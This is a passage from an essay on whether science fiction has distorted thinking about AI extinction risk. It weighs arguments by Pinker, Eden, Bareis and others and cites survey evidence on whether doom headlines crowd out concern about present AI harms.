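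Other writers' arguments do depend on machines becoming conscious. Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of the papers they reviewed linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar mental states, often without showing how a machine could acquire them. One paper predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. They also found that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and political conditions that advanced AI would require. These are serious faults, and the reliance on consciousness looks much like an idea taken from films. But the review covered only papers in two academic databases. It left out the books, lectures and online essays in which many of the best-known arguments appeared, so it is a better guide to the average paper than to the strongest arguments.

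The last row of the table also shows that drama can make people too calm. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's question about when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly dies out and nothing replaces it. Such a film would have no story left to tell after the extinction. An audience that has often watched people defeat the machines may come to expect that outcome, just as an audience that expects a villain may see no danger in a polite chatbot.

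### Warnings that sound like films

Fiction can also lead people to dismiss a claim that might be true. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) draws on a collection of essays by supporters and critics of the singularity, which Eden had helped to edit. Most of the essayists who discussed the risks rejected the idea of a robot uprising, but critics often attacked the plots of films, and some even attributed those plots to researchers who had disowned them. Eden thought this made the whole debate look illegitimate. The mistake he describes is real, though he had an interest in making this argument because he was writing for a think tank that wanted people to take the subject seriously.

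Pinker comes close to arguing that a fictional origin counts against an idea. He says that events have repeatedly refuted the dark predictions of technological prophets, and that "the numbers '1984' and '2001' are good reminders". But *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a novel and *2001* is a film. Neither Orwell nor Kubrick was forecasting events for that year, so the fact that their stories did not come true is as poor a guide to real machines as the fear that a story causes.

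A critic could make a better argument from past failed predictions than from fiction. If most predictions of technological catastrophe have been wrong, a new one deserves some suspicion. To be fair, the critic would have to collect the predictions before looking at the results and include the ones that came true. The critic would also have to decide how to count cases like the Y2K bug, which appears among the old scares in the introduction to Pinker's essay. Programmers spent years fixing software before 2000, so the lack of a disaster doesn't prove there was no problem.

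Hopes can also come from fiction. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, observes that philosophers, computer scientists and science fiction writers use words such as "intelligence" and "autonomy" in different senses. She thinks this confusion can produce "euphoric complacency" as well as despair. Several heads of AI companies admire Banks's novels about a happy civilisation run by machines, and a debunking argument would apply to any optimism based on them.

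Critics object that Skynet's hatred is a human attitude given to a machine with no explanation of how the machine would come to have it. Some sceptics do the same with reassuring attitudes. Wilks suggests that a superintelligence might feel about humanity as religious people feel about their creator, and calls this at least as plausible as Bostrom's view. The Live Science article suggests, in what it admits is speculation, that "a true intelligence" might recognise the limits of its experience and tread with caution. Neither explains how a machine would come to have such gratitude or humility.

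### What survives of the charge

The charge that fiction has distorted thinking about AI risk does not refute an argument. If an argument's premises support its conclusion without the story, the story's faults don't matter. A researcher's love of science fiction is also irrelevant unless it explains why the researcher accepted a premise that the evidence doesn't support.

A fictional origin still counts against beliefs that have no other support. A viewer who is certain that machines will rebel, but can give no reason except that it seems obvious, should be much less certain. It also counts, less strongly, against experts' estimates. An estimate of 10 per cent or more for human extinction combines arguments with judgements about how far they apply, and nobody knows how much stories influence those judgements. The best response is for experts to say which premises their estimates depend on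 and how likely they think each one is, so that others can see which parts rest on argument and which on intuition.

Ball and Bareis and colleagues also claim that dramatic warnings draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. This could be true even if the warnings were correct. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the claim as it applies to the public, but the experiments did not measure how ministers and newspaper editors divide their time. Ministers and editors have much more influence than the average reader over which harms governments deal with first.
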